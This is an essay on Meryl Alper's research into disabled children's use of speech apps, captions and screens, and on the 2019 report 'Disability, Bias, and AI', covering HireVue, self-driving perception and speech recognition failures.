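# Meryl Alper's work on disability, communication technology and AI

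## Alper's career and the ideas behind the research

Meryl Alper is an associate professor of communication studies at Northeastern University in Boston who researches how disabled children and their families use media and technology. She has written three books for MIT Press: *Digital Youth with Disabilities* (2014), *Giving Voice* (2017) and *Kids Across the Spectrums* (2023). Her degrees are in communication and history, and only a small part of her published work is about AI. She spent years with families whose children talk through a tablet or rely on everyday software to learn and make friends. Her work bears on AI because the questions she examined with these families, such as whom the designers had in mind and which families could afford the product, also apply to AI systems.

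### From children's television to Northeastern

Alper came to research through children's television. As an undergraduate at Northwestern University, she worked in a children's digital media laboratory and interned at Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*. She graduated in 2005. According to her curriculum vitae, she coordinated programme schedules at Disney Channel from 2005 to 2008, then worked on Nickelodeon's preschool series as a research manager from 2008 to 2010. According to the biography in *Can We Talk?*, the Berkman Klein Center's record of a public discussion at Harvard in May 2017, her work at Nickelodeon was formative research, which means trying out material on children while the producers can still change it.

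In 2010 she began graduate study at the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism at the University of Southern California (USC), earning an M.A. in 2013 and a Ph.D. in 2015. USC Annenberg's *Doctoral Graduate Meryl Alper* gives the title of her dissertation as "Home Screen Home: How Parents of Children with Disabilities Navigate Family Media Use". The media scholar Henry Jenkins supervised it.

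Northeastern hired Alper as an assistant professor in 2015 and promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2021. Since 2024 she has also held two affiliate posts there, one in communication sciences and disorders and one in a programme on health, humanities and society. From 2015 to 2018 she was a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. USC Annenberg's profile of her, which dates from her early years at Northeastern, still lists that affiliation as current.

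Alper has continued to work in television alongside her academic career, advising on series for PBS KIDS and Apple TV+ since 2015. Her academic work has come to include a 2019 workshop on disability and AI and, more recently, industry-funded research on headsets. The latest keynote Alper lists in *Alper Study Flyer* (2025) is from October 2025, at the Connected Learning Summit at MIT. It was about supporting neurodivergent learners, people whose minds work differently from what others treat as typical, including autistic people and people with ADHD.

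### The videos that did not fit

Alper had not planned to study disability. In *Meryl Alper on 'Craptions', Assistive Technologies* (2022), an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology, she traced the subject to one of her first graduate projects. Apple had just released the iPad, and parents were posting YouTube videos of their small children unwrapping it and playing with it. She meant to analyse the parents' claims, such as that the device was amazing or that a toddler who could work it must be very clever.

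A second set of videos did not fit the analysis, and Alper said she did not know how to code them, or sort them into categories. In these videos, parents of disabled children were surprised when their child used the touchscreen to show knowledge of letters, numbers or concepts that the parents had not known the child had. Alper had studied child development and had watched children learn from television, but she had hardly considered how disability shapes the way a child learns with a device.

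Such videos are weak evidence about the iPad's effects, because parents choose what to film and post, and no one tested the children before and after. But the parents were mostly reporting that they had underestimated their children, not that the tablet had taught them anything. That is an awkward finding for researchers, because a child's silence, or a poor result on a test that requires speech or handwriting, may reflect the way the child was tested rather than what the child understands.

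Alper next took a class on assistive technology in USC's occupational therapy department. Assistive technology means devices and software meant to help disabled people do things, such as a screen reader, which reads web pages aloud to blind users. The field extends far beyond computers, and the class also covered how to position a person's body and how to prevent pressure sores in people who use wheelchairs. Some scholars reject the label because all useful technology assists somebody, and Alper told The Good Robot that the phone in a person's pocket can be assistive technology too.

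Alper became interested in one branch of the field, augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which covers ways of communicating that add to or replace speech. Some, like gestures, need no equipment. Others use something simple, such as a board of letters that a person points at to spell out a sentence, or something expensive, such as the computerised voice that the physicist Stephen Hawking used. Alper noticed that AAC has "communication" in its name, yet she could not find it anywhere in her own discipline's literature on mobile communication. Clinicians knew about these devices but media scholars did not, and much of her later work addresses that gap.

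### Studying disability as a non-disabled researcher

"I don't identify as a disabled person," Alper told The Good Robot, and she connected this with how she came to the subject. Practising clinicians introduced her to it, so she had to read, talk to people and position her work to keep the medical view from always coming first.

She had made the same disclosure before. In *Digital Youth with Disabilities* (Jenkins, 2014), a two-part interview that shares its title with her first book, she told her supervisor that she has "to work very hard to see things from a point of view" she cannot fully understand. She said she looks to disabled activists such as Lydia Brown for leadership. At the 2017 Harvard event, she added that she is white and upper-middle-class and spoke of the power that comes with interpreting other people's lives.

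Disclosure does not remove the difficulty, which was partly practical in Alper's early work because much of what she knew about the children came from their parents. A typical case, which she described to Jenkins, is Kevin, a 13-year-old autistic boy who does not speak. His mother, Rebecca, reported that he had spelled "Indiana Jones" in letter tiles before he could spell his own name, and that he picked up words like "prologue" from the menu of a Harry Potter DVD. The account is persuasive, but it comes from Rebecca rather than Kevin. Alper acknowledges in an endnote to the 2014 book that disabled adults sometimes feel parents drown them out.

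### Two models of disability, and ableism

Under the medical model, disability is an impairment in the individual, to be treated or corrected. The model affects ordinary life, as in the case of Kevin and his DVD menus. Alper told Jenkins that clinicians and behavioural therapists tend to see a pathology when an autistic child watches film credits over and over. Once they class the habit as a symptom, stopping it seems sensible to them, and nobody finds out that the boy is learning to spell.

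Under the social model, disability results from environments and attitudes that exclude people. Its supporters distinguish impairment, a difference in the body, from disability, which society adds. For example, a deaf teenager has a hearing impairment, but missing captions are what exclude the teenager from an online video, and the publisher could add them.

The social model has an obvious weakness in dealing with pain and fatigue. A person with chronic fatigue will still be exhausted in a perfectly accessible building. Alper accepted this objection in the interview with Jenkins. She said that people need the medical model's solutions for pain, discomfort and fatigue, and that the social model leaves out how an individual experiences disability and how impairment and surroundings affect each other. She was siding with critical disability studies, a field whose scholars challenge both models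 and treat disability as a political matter, connected to race, class and gender. This view seems right, but it gives designers less clear guidance. A designer following the medical model would fix the body, and one following the social model would fix the building. A designer who accepts the critical view has to find out what a particular person needs.

Ableism is discrimination in favour of non-disabled people. It can occur without hostility, as a case from Alper's fieldwork shows. Cory, a preschool boy whose disability impairs his speech, talks mainly through an iPad app called Proloquo2Go, which speaks the words and symbols he selects. His mother, Perri, told Alper that when she takes him to the playground, she imagines the other parents thinking, "Look at that parent, giving that child an iPad." Cory can walk and has plenty of energy, so from across the playground he does not look disabled.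 When Alper told the story to Jenkins, she was fair to the other parents, who could hardly have guessed what the tablet was for. There is no sign that any of them said anything; Perri inferred the disapproval. The idea that good parents keep children off screens was formed with speaking children in mind, but Perri still felt guilty for going against it.

### *Digital Youth with Disabilities* (2014)

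That rule is the main target of Alper's first book, a short survey she wrote as a doctoral student. *Digital Youth with Disabilities* (Alper, 2014) reviews research on how disabled people aged three to twenty-two use media at home, mostly in the United States. She draws on communication, sociology, anthropology and human-computer interaction, and adds examples from the fieldwork she had begun in October 2012. In 2009 about 6.5 million American students, or 13 percent, counted as disabled. Researchers had written a good deal about computers in special education and technology for therapy, but had paid little attention to what disabled children do with media for fun. Alper argues that this is because adults value such children's play as a tool for diagnosis or treatment and seldom for its own sake.

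"Screen time" is the total time a child spends with any screen. In 2001, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, advised parents to limit it to one or two hours a day. Alper collects other scholars' general criticisms of the idea, such as that it lumps together devices with quite different uses, and asks how each applies to disabled children. The lumping becomes absurd for a child like Cory, who uses an iPad to talk, because a one-hour limit on the iPad would also limit talking to an hour.

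This is her best example, but it is a stronger argument against the popular slogan than against the doctors. As Alper reports, the Academy specified in 2013 that its limits concern "entertainment screen media", and a speech app is not entertainment. Campaigns for screen-free weeks made no such distinction. Another detail from Perri's interview is harder for the Academy to answer. Only a DVD helped Cory sit still through a difficult 45-minute medical treatment every day. A DVD is entertainment, so it would use up a large part of his daily allowance.

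Alper's more original argument is that the guidelines are written for children who would eat, sleep and concentrate normally if someone switched the television off, which many disabled children would not. Warnings about screens usually concern weight, sleep and attention. Alper points out that seizures, anxiety or medication can keep a child awake, so a screen in the bedroom at night may be a result of bad sleep rather than its cause. Health authorities describe screen use as sedentary and as taking very little energy, but a child who controls a computer by eye gaze may find it hard physical work. A child in a wheelchair, who spends much of the day sitting down, would count as sedentary even without a screen.

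She makes a similar point about exercise. Several studies had found that disabled children spend more time with screens at home than other children. Alper suggests that screens may fill time that was already empty, because adapted sports equipment is expensive, accessible playgrounds are few, and many schools leave disabled children out of physical education. The usual interpretation is that screens push out sport and outdoor play.

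Her criticism of the evidence is often sharp. One much-noticed study linked video games to "intense symptoms of ADHD" in a sample of 72 teenagers, of whom two had a diagnosis. She contrasts such work with a British study of more than eleven thousand children, in which researchers found no relationship between television and electronic games at age five and attention problems at age seven. Sometimes, though, she claims more than her evidence supports. One of her section headings states flatly that screen time does not displace other activities, but the text supports only the weaker claim that no long-term study had shown that it does. Lack of proof of harm is a good reason to doubt a strict limit, but it does not show that heavy use is harmless, for disabled children or for anyone else, and most of the research available to her relied on small samples and parents' reports.

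The book predates the current debates about AI. It comes closest to them in a passage on YouTube's automatic captions, which Alper calls "notoriously poor". She adds that deaf users could not search only for videos with proper captions.

In the last chapter, Alper lists gaps in the research. Researchers knew little about how disabled teenagers used newer platforms such as Snapchat and Instagram, or online communities built around a particular disability. They also did not know how race, class and gender affected disabled children's use of technology, although one study had found that parents expected disabled girls to be less interested in computers and that the girls therefore had fewer chances to use them. No one had substantially evaluated the special education section of Apple's App Store, which held some of the store's most expensive apps, so parents had to rely mostly on the sellers'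 claims. Alper also wanted research on whether motion-controlled games get disabled children moving, how families use creative tools such as the programming language Scratch, and how schools could build on what children learn at home.

Earlier in the book, Alper describes another gap, in research on autism. People often say that autistic children are naturally drawn to technology. Alper found that this claim was widespread but the evidence for it was thin. Most studies took place in a laboratory or relied on parents' reports, and very few researchers had watched autistic children use media in their own homes. She later did that fieldwork herself, in Los Angeles and Boston, for her 2023 book.

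## Speech technology: tablets that talk and machines that listen

*Giving Voice* (2017), Alper's second book, grew out of her doctoral research with families like Cory's, whose children talk through an iPad. They use Proloquo2Go, an app from the Dutch company AssistiveWare. A child taps words or icons, which appear in a white bar at the top of the screen. When the child taps the bar, the iPad reads them aloud in synthetic (computer-generated) speech. At the Berkman Klein Center event in 2017, Alper said the app was less sophisticated than the software on older, purpose-built speech devices. But those devices were bulky and expensive, and when they broke, families waited a long time for a replacement.

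Newspapers covered the iPad version enthusiastically. Alper discusses this coverage in *Can Technology Really ‘Give Voice’ to Disabled People?*, an excerpt from the book that Pacific Standard published in March 2018 and that a 2019 report on disability and AI later used. The excerpt opens with Enrique Mendez, a nine-year-old with Down syndrome. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the app gave him "a true voice". Alper found almost the same headlines from 1977 and 1979, about portable speech aids that now look outdated. She objects that such stories focus on the device, and readers seldom learn what a child went on to say with it. AssistiveWare still uses similar language to sell Proloquo2Go, which it describes in an App Store listing as an app that "provides a voice to over 200,000 individuals".

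### Twenty families in Los Angeles

Alper wanted to know what happened after the reporter left. Over 16 months, ending in spring 2014, she studied the families of 20 children aged 3 to 13 in greater Los Angeles. All the children had a developmental disability, such as autism or cerebral palsy, and spoke with great difficulty or not at all. She watched two speech-language pathologists train families at home, interviewed parents, sat in on parent workshops and user groups, and asked school-district staff how they handed out equipment. *“Doing Being a Latina,” or Performing Identities Through a Computer Voice*, a commentary on the book from the anthropologists' group CASTAC, reports that the families' household incomes ranged from under $25,000 to over $100,000 a year. Nine of the 20 families were not white.

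Alper chose children who had the same app on the same tablet, so any differences between them had to come from something else. This design helped show how a problem comes about, though a sample of 20 from one city cannot show how common it is.

Much of it came from how the family had got the iPad. In Greene's *Author Interview* (2017), Alper said that better-off families tended to own the device, while poorer families usually had one owned by the school district, unless a charity had paid for it. Families who owned the iPad could put YouTube on it or sync the speech app with an online storage account, while those with a school iPad had to accept the district's rules. The book's main finding is therefore that devices advertised as giving "voice to the voiceless" remain subject to the inequalities of money, schooling and status that already divide the families who use them.

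Status is the least obvious of these. Alper found that working-class parents often talked about the iPad differently from therapists and school staff, and the staff's view usually prevailed. Some parents were worn out from persuading experts that a child who did not speak could still think and feel. One father, Nelson, told her that the district hesitated to issue his daughter Stephanie an iPad because it expected her to drop the device. The district took three years to provide one. By then her parents had bought their own, with a heavy-duty case, and Stephanie had dropped it a couple of times without damaging it. Alper devotes a whole chapter to cases, which mattered because the district could have taken a cracked screen as proof that Stephanie was not competent to have the device.

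### Moira's iPad and Beatriz's sister

Moira, an autistic girl, had apraxia of speech, a disorder in which the brain has trouble coordinating the movements needed to talk. She used an iPad from her school in class and at home until the district announced that iPads would stay on campus. Her mother, Vanessa, heard that other children had been throwing theirs into swimming pools. Vanessa wrote to the district that the rule violated Moira's individualised education plan, which sets out what a school must provide for a disabled student, and asked for time to buy a device for home. One morning she sent the iPad to school with misgivings, and it did not come back.

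The district had a legitimate concern about the cost of replacing water-damaged iPads. But federal law required it to give Moira a way to communicate, and children need to communicate outside school hours too. The university's article *Professor examines benefits, social inequalities of voice technologies* quotes Alper's judgment in the book that the measure was "short-sighted" and put protecting the iPad ahead of protecting Moira.

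The same article oversimplifies a little by presenting the case as one of poverty and stating that the family could not afford a replacement. In a later article, Alper lists Moira's household income as between $50,000 and $100,000, well above that of the poorest families she has studied, though Vanessa was a single mother on a tight budget. A rich family could have bought a second iPad the same day, but for everyone else, the problem was that the district owned the iPad Moira used to talk.

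Another family had access to the school's device, but the parents did not much want it. They were Mexican immigrants with money troubles, and one of them spoke no English. Alper told The Good Robot that they had an iPad from the government with the approved app, but they went to a discount warehouse and bought a Kindle Fire, a cheaper tablet made by Amazon. They used a simple app on it that plays back recordings, and their older daughter recorded the phrases for her non-speaking sister.

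This appears to be the family from the book that CASTAC describes, in which ten-year-old Beatriz spoke with the recorded voice of her sister Ariana. Their father found that Proloquo2Go sometimes "sounds too automated", but he liked the recordings "because it was her sister's voice", with the right age and tone.

Alper blames the school district for treating the iPad as a medical device and disregarding what the family valued. She is right about what the district missed, but its choice also had merit. Proloquo2Go let Beatriz put words together into sentences nobody had planned for her, while recordings limited her to what Ariana had thought to record. The family had to choose between a voice that sounded like one of them and a larger vocabulary, and it is understandable that a speech therapist and a father would choose differently.

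Language widened the gap between school and home. Most speech devices that American schools hand out speak English. One specialist told Alper about a boy who would have no use for such a device at home because his parents speak Korean. In some situations, no device was suitable. A father called Peter wanted his son Danny to be able to gesture "yes" and "no" because he feared that a police officer would see Danny reach for his talker and think it was a gun.

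### The mother who thanked Steve Jobs

Alper has been candid about a disagreement with one parent in the study over the iPad's importance. She had remarked to the mother, who had two autistic children, one of whom did not speak, that surely Steve Jobs alone was not to thank for the technology and that it was not "revolutionary". The mother was taken aback and said that she did thank Steve Jobs and did think it was revolutionary.

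Alper told The Good Robot that a parent's emotional experience of a technology is as valid as a scholar's way of talking about it. One could add that this mother knew, as Alper did not, what life had been like before the iPad. Her testimony counts against any reading of *Giving Voice* in which the benefits are an illusion, though it does not refute the argument about inequality, since a device can transform one family's life and still be unavailable to another. Alper herself does not read the book as saying the benefits are an illusion. In a 2018 Northeastern University interview, *The power of ‘voice,’ and empowering the voiceless*, she described the effects on families as positive, negative and "sometimes of little impact at all".

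Reviewers liked the book, and in 2018 the American Sociological Association's section on disability gave it an award for outstanding publication. Their reservations are mostly about whom Alper talked to. Kasnitz (2021), in *Review of Giving Voice*, writes as a 70-year-old with a significant speech impairment who has resisted speech devices all her life. She believes disability studies should put disabled people's experience first, and she notes that this study "centers parents". She accepts this because the parents' words are so well chosen that the children come alive, but she finds the sorting of families by privilege "a bit simplistic". She hopes Alper will return in 20 or 30 years to see what became of the children.

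In *Review of Giving voice*, Stewart (2017), a former classroom teacher, wanted to hear from teachers and classroom aides as well. Children spend up to eight hours a day at school, and she wanted to know whether they used the device to talk to their friends there. This is a fair question that a study centered on the home could not answer.

Before either review appeared, Alper had answered this kind of criticism by telling Greene that there is no pure child's voice. Even in the user groups where teenagers practised talking to one another with their devices, a speech-language pathologist ran the meeting and parents attended. Alper also counted other things as expression, such as the music a non-speaking autistic girl played loudly in her bedroom, which her mother used to judge her mood. This usefully widens the idea of voice, but Kasnitz's objection stands because the mother interpreted the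 music.

### Whose voice the computer has

A child who talks through a computer has to use the voice it provides. In *Talking Like a “Princess”* (2017), an essay on speaking machines, Alper writes that synthetic speech has by default sounded like an adult white man. She attributes this to the backgrounds of the engineers who built the commercial voices of the late 20th century.

The menu in Proloquo2Go supports part of the complaint. In June 2016, according to CASTAC, the app offered 24 voices in American English, about two-thirds of them male. Some of the men's voices came in variants such as "Happy", "Sad" and "Up Close", while the women's were all labelled "Female Adult". There was no voice for a teenage girl or a Latina girl. The list shows that the choice was unequal but gives less evidence of why.

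Developers have done a good deal to offer more varied voices. The school system in Beatriz's case later offered a voice based on a Latina girl's. By December 2019, Proloquo2Go had 40 voices, including an Indian woman's and a Scottish woman's. Apple (2023) reported that AssistiveWare's newer app, Proloquo, had 49 voices, recorded from children and adults.

Apple's Personal Voice, which the company previewed in May 2023, clones a particular person's voice. Apple designed it for people at risk of losing their speech, who can record themselves while they still can. A child who has never spoken has no speech to record, but can use someone else's voice. Gus Communication Devices, which makes the rival speech app TalkTablet PRO, advertises that users can speak with a friend's Personal Voice as well as their own.

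For a family like Beatriz's, this could remove the dilemma. A clone of Ariana's voice could say any sentence Beatriz composed, including ones Ariana would never have agreed to record. Beatriz would benefit, but Ariana would need to understand what lending her voice would allow. These are companies' descriptions of their own products, so they establish what the software can do but not whether children like using it. Somebody also still has to pick the voice, and Kasnitz noticed that in Alper's interviews the parents had usually done so.

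### Machines that listen

Speech recognition, software that turns spoken words into text or commands, poses the opposite problem, because the user has to produce speech that the software can recognise. In January 2017, Alper advised designers in the Connected Learning Alliance's *Watchworthy Wednesday* (2017) that a push towards voice control, as with Amazon's Alexa, could create new barriers for people with speech impairments. A few months later, at Harvard, she said that a voice assistant can also be a great help to someone who has trouble using their hands. Voice control becomes a problem when it is the only way to use a device.

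*Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*, a 2024 Harvard Gazette article, describes one researcher who relies on speech recognition and another whom it failed to understand. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, developed nerve pain in her hands in 2015, just before starting a doctorate, and could no longer type. She taught herself to write code by dictation and says she would have no career without it. Lawrence Weru, a Harvard researcher who stutters, asked Siri for directions, and it did not understand him when he stuttered. He suspects the developers had not trained it on speech like his, and he worries about a future in which people must talk to a machine to book a doctor's appointment or apply for a job.

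Weru was recalling the Siri of the early 2010s, and later systems may well handle a stutter better. But Amazon has acknowledged the problem. Its *Alexa accessibility features extend to Fire tablets* describes Edwin, a 61-year-old with a speech disability who runs his home with smart devices. Alexa often fails to understand him, so he controls some devices through an app and asks his caregivers to speak to Alexa for the rest. Amazon responded with Tap to Alexa, which lets him touch the screen instead. This is sensible and follows from Alper's warning, since it gives him another way to use Alexa, but it doesn't help Alexa understand his speech.

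The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign with backing from large technology companies, addresses the cause that Weru suspects. It collects recordings of people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, so that developers can train speech recognition on them. More data should help the people it covers. But Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer who studies AI fairness, urged caution about disability data in general, telling the Harvard Gazette that developers sort people into categories and many disabled people fall outside them. Speech recognition could still fail for someone with a rare condition or several conditions at once.

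### Captions that are better than nothing

Automated captions use the same technology, and Alper criticised YouTube's in her first book. Her criticism was sharper by 2022, after two years of remote teaching and video calls. She told The Good Robot that captioning was not her own research subject and credited scholars and activists such as Rikki Poynter. Activists used the hashtag #NoMoreCraptions for bad captions.

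Alper said that captions can confuse people more than having none when the result is a "word salad". She described event organisers who switch on automatic captions, feel inclusive and never fix the errors, leaving disabled people to correct the text or make their own transcripts. She added that captions make videos searchable, which helps companies target advertising, so a company may want captions even if it cares little whether deaf viewers can follow them.

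The "word salad" part of the argument depends on how bad the captions are, and speech recognition has improved. Saphra told the Gazette how much the falling word error rate (the share of words a system gets wrong) had mattered to her work. As that rate falls, more captions are "better than nothing."

The point about labour holds up better. Saphra can correct mistakes in her dictation because she knows what she said, but a deaf viewer cannot check a caption against the sound. If the software drops the word "not" from a lecture on drug doses, the sentence may still read normally, which makes the mistake harder to catch than garbled text. Somebody who can hear the recording has to check the captions, and better software gives the publisher another excuse not to. Alper's curriculum vitae lists her chapter "Good technology is accessible, not just 'good enough'" in a 2024 book by the podcast's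 hosts, and the title sums up her position.

### Who pays and who decides

Alper had by then named this way of thinking. In *Critical Media Access Studies*, Alper (2021) argues that researchers should examine the word "accessible" instead of assuming it describes something good. Her argument covers access to media, such as a screen reader reading out a web page, and access to other people through media, such as live captions that let a deaf person follow a conversation. In both cases she asks who actually benefits.

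Her evidence comes from "autism-friendly" sessions at museums, cinemas and theatres, where staff soften the lights and sound and let children move about. Of 27 autistic children whose families she interviewed, 17 seldom or never went. Some of the children had no trouble with ordinary screenings, and some parents preferred them, so that number doesn't measure exclusion. Danae, a mother with an income under $25,000 and a five-year-old autistic son, Anthony, could afford regular admission to the children's museum but not its special access session. Her food-benefits card got them in for two dollars, or one dollar on a Friday evening, while the special session cost nine dollars for non-members.

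Some speech technology has become cheaper. Around the end of 2019 Proloquo2Go cost $249.99, on top of at least $300 for an iPad. App Store's *Another Voice* lists an app with AI-generated voices for 99 cents, which a father first made for his six-year-old autistic daughter. It has no ready-made boards, the screens of words and symbols a child chooses from, so a parent has to build them. That takes time and confidence, which Alper found to be as unevenly distributed as money. Families who prefer a cheaper tablet also have more apps to choose from than Beatriz's parents did. OMazing Kids' *Major update for the Feature Matching Chart for Robust Android AAC Apps* (2025), an October post on a speech therapist's blog, added four apps to its comparison of full-featured speech apps for Android and Amazon Fire tablets, and removed three.

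Ownership has changed much less. AssistiveWare offers schools half price on Proloquo4Text, its app for people who type, if they buy at least 20 licences. This helps school districts but not a parent who needs one copy, and it makes it a little more likely that a child will talk through something the school owns. Districts can still decide that their iPads must stay on campus. Moira's device stayed at school overnight, so even the best synthetic voice would not have been available to her at home.

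## The 2019 report "Disability, Bias, and AI"

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report Alper wrote with ten other people, is the publication that ties her most directly to AI. The AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University (NYU) that studies AI's effects on society, published it in November 2019. The report followed a workshop on disability and AI bias that the institute held on 28 March with NYU's Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft. AI bias means systematic errors or unequal treatment by an AI system that affect particular groups. The thirty participants included disability scholars, computer scientists and staff from Microsoft and IBM. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now is the lead author and the others are listed alphabetically, so Alper's second place doesn't indicate how much she wrote.

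Her individual contribution is hard to make out. She attended the workshop, co-wrote the report, and supplied two quotations from her 2018 essay on whether technology can "give voice". One is the statistic that a billion people, or 15 percent of the world's population, have some form of disability. In the other, she objects that attempts to include disabled people through "primarily technological interventions" seldom account for how culture, law and policy exclude them. She was writing about speech devices, a year before the workshop. The report reasonably extends her point to AI bias, but that extension is the work of all eleven authors. Two of the others, Sara Hendren and Mara Mills, contributed the introduction to disability studies near the start, which they had presented at the workshop.

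### Why a new category is not enough

By 2019 researchers had shown that many AI systems work worse for women and people of colour, but they had mostly left disability out. Whittaker and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that software for moderating online conversations rated texts as more "toxic" if they mentioned disability. A filter meant to stop abuse could therefore remove a comment because its writer mentions being deaf.

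Developers usually address bias by comparing groups. For example, they check whether a face recognition system works equally well on lighter and darker skin and, if it does not, add pictures of the people it fails on. Whittaker and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly for disability. Disability includes asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder as well as blindness. Many conditions are invisible, and some come and go within a day. Under the social model, disability also depends partly on a person's surroundings, which a label on the person leaves out. Race, class and gender also affect who gets the label.

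This is a good argument against a single "disabled" category, but it is weaker against narrower categories. Someone building speech recognition can collect recordings of people who stutter without first defining disability.

### The woman who rolls backwards

The report's best-known example comes from Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto, who also attended the workshop. To see how AI models for self-driving cars would treat people who behave unexpectedly, she showed them footage of a friend who often pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair. All the models would have run her over. The developers said these were immature models that could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus later tested smarter ones, they would also have run her friend over, "with greater confidence".

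Treviranus presumed that the newer models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and therefore predicted that her friend would go the other way. This is plausible. If the person in the wheelchair moves forwards in 999 of every 1,000 training clips, a model that always predicts "forwards" is right 99.9 percent of the time, and adding a million more clips in the same proportions would only reinforce that prediction.

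Treviranus's account is still an anecdote about one woman. As quoted in the report, it does not include how many models Treviranus tested, what data they were trained on or how often they failed, and her explanation is a guess. Whittaker and colleagues nevertheless draw a sweeping conclusion from it: "No amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem."

That sentence can be read in two ways. The stronger reading is that accuracy for unusual people cannot improve however much data developers collect. There is little evidence for this. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, write that driving software may fail to recognise wheelchair users even after training on data that include them, but their source is again Treviranus. Adding data about the people a system gets wrong is also different from adding more of the same data. If the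 developers added thousands of clips of people rolling backwards, "always forwards" would become a bad guess, and training would favour other clues, such as where the woman was a second ago.

The report itself contains evidence against the strong reading, that more data cannot help. It warns that a car whose training data leave out people in wheelchairs will probably not recognise them as pedestrians, and it calls collecting more data an "intuitive response" to a serious threat. That makes little sense if more data cannot help. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) also rejects the idea that AI is bound to be biased against disabled people, and traces the bias to particular decisions by designers. Neither work compares a system's accuracy before and after adding the missing cases, so neither refutes the strong reading. It is still probably false, and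 projects that record disabled people's speech to train better software depend on its being false.

There is much better support for the weak reading, that data alone will not settle who decides what a system is for and what counts as success. Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagine software that reviews medical records to help decide who gets disability benefits. Designers who hold the medical model would have it search for diagnoses and impairments, while those who hold the social model would have it search the same records for barriers in the person's surroundings and for what the person has trouble doing. The designers would still have to choose between the models if they had more records.

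Developers usually judge captions by their word error rate. Research that Wang and colleagues review found that missing punctuation troubles deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than misspelled words do, but the error rate does not reflect this. A company could therefore halve its error rate by training on more speech without making its captions any less tiring to read.

The safety of a self-driving car depends partly on how its designers choose to handle uncertainty. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle and back. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether it would also have misclassified a wheelchair user, but this case can't settle that. Training the software on more pictures of people pushing bicycles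 might have helped, as might a rule that the car slows down whenever the software can't identify what is ahead. That rule would also protect a woman rolling backwards in a wheelchair.

### HireVue, a system working as designed

An AI system can cause harm even when it works as its buyer intended. The report's main example is HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to large employers. In 2019 its software analysed applicants' speech, tone of voice and facial movements and recommended whom to interview next. HireVue built its models with client firms, using employees the firms had rewarded and promoted as examples of success. An applicant whose face or voice differed from theirs could score badly.

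Whittaker and colleagues quote an earlier study by Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea, who wrote that the method "massively discriminates" against many people whose disability affects the face or voice, such as those who have had a stroke. No figure exists for how many such people HireVue rejected, and the company did not open its system to outsiders who could have counted them. The objection to reading faces hardly depends on such a figure, though, because no scientific evidence linked a person's facial movements to competence at work.

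HireVue had also applied for a patent on software that would detect disability from video. The stated aim was to reduce discrimination by adjusting disabled applicants' scores. Whittaker and colleagues doubt that employers would keep to that aim if another use were more profitable. Even if they did, the software would have to guess which applicants were disabled, without anyone asking them, before adjusting their scores.

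HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis, the most criticised part of its assessments, from all new ones early in 2020, because software for analysing language had improved so much that the video images added little. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue a year earlier, pointed out that the company also acknowledged the public outcry. At the same time, HireVue published the results of an outside audit and quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness, though they had examined only one assessment, for applicants early in their careers. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still used intonation and behaviour, which left much of the problem in place for people with unusual voices.

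In March 2025, four organisations filed a complaint about exactly this with Colorado's civil rights division and the federal agency for equal employment, according to Public Justice (2025), which was one of the four. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) sets out her side. D.K. had worked several tax seasons for Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, and had earned a bonus every year. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit sent her to a HireVue interview in which some of the spoken material had no subtitles. She had asked for a human captioner but did not get one. Intuit turned her down, and the feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

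These are allegations, and an important one, that HireVue's software probably hurt D.K., is inferred from the feedback. The complaint describes how the software can transcribe and score an applicant's answers, and cites a 2024 study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke. The allegation about missing subtitles does not depend on whether any software scored her.

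The same document describes an earlier episode, in which Intuit used software to check how closely its staff followed a phone script. D.K. followed hers, but the software failed to recognize some of her speech because of her deaf accent and marked her down. According to the ACLU, her supervisors said they could do nothing about the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well. If this is accurate, her managers knew the software was wrong and changed her job to accommodate it.

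Other companies now face similar complaints. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose test Emotify asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles tests used to diagnose autism, so it could screen out autistic people who would do the job well.

### Privacy, design and remedies

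In the later chapters, Whittaker and colleagues discuss the risks that better data would pose to the people who provide it. They describe a cooperative in France whose members, all with rare illnesses, pool their health data in the hope of better treatment. In a country without guaranteed healthcare, they warn, a member who shared such data could lose insurance or a job. One workshop participant could not buy a life insurance policy because of an anxiety disorder. People with rare conditions are often the easiest to identify in a dataset, although they are also the people it most needs.

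Some systems infer disabilities that people have not disclosed. Researchers had proposed detecting Parkinson's disease from the way a person moves a computer mouse. A correct result could help a patient who asked for it, but an employer or insurer could use it too. Participants also described poorly paid online workers who label people in datasets as "disabled" on little more than a hunch, which may mislead developers who buy the data.

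The chapter on design starts from a slogan of the disability rights movement, "Nothing About Us Without Us". For years engineers have built systems to recognise American Sign Language that were of little use, largely because the engineers did not involve deaf people or others who sign. The chapter uses design strategist Liz Jackson's term "disability dongle" for clever devices that leave a plainer need unmet, such as a stair-climbing wheelchair for a building that lacks a ramp. Disabled programmers who want to build something better often find that programming tools do not work with a screen reader.

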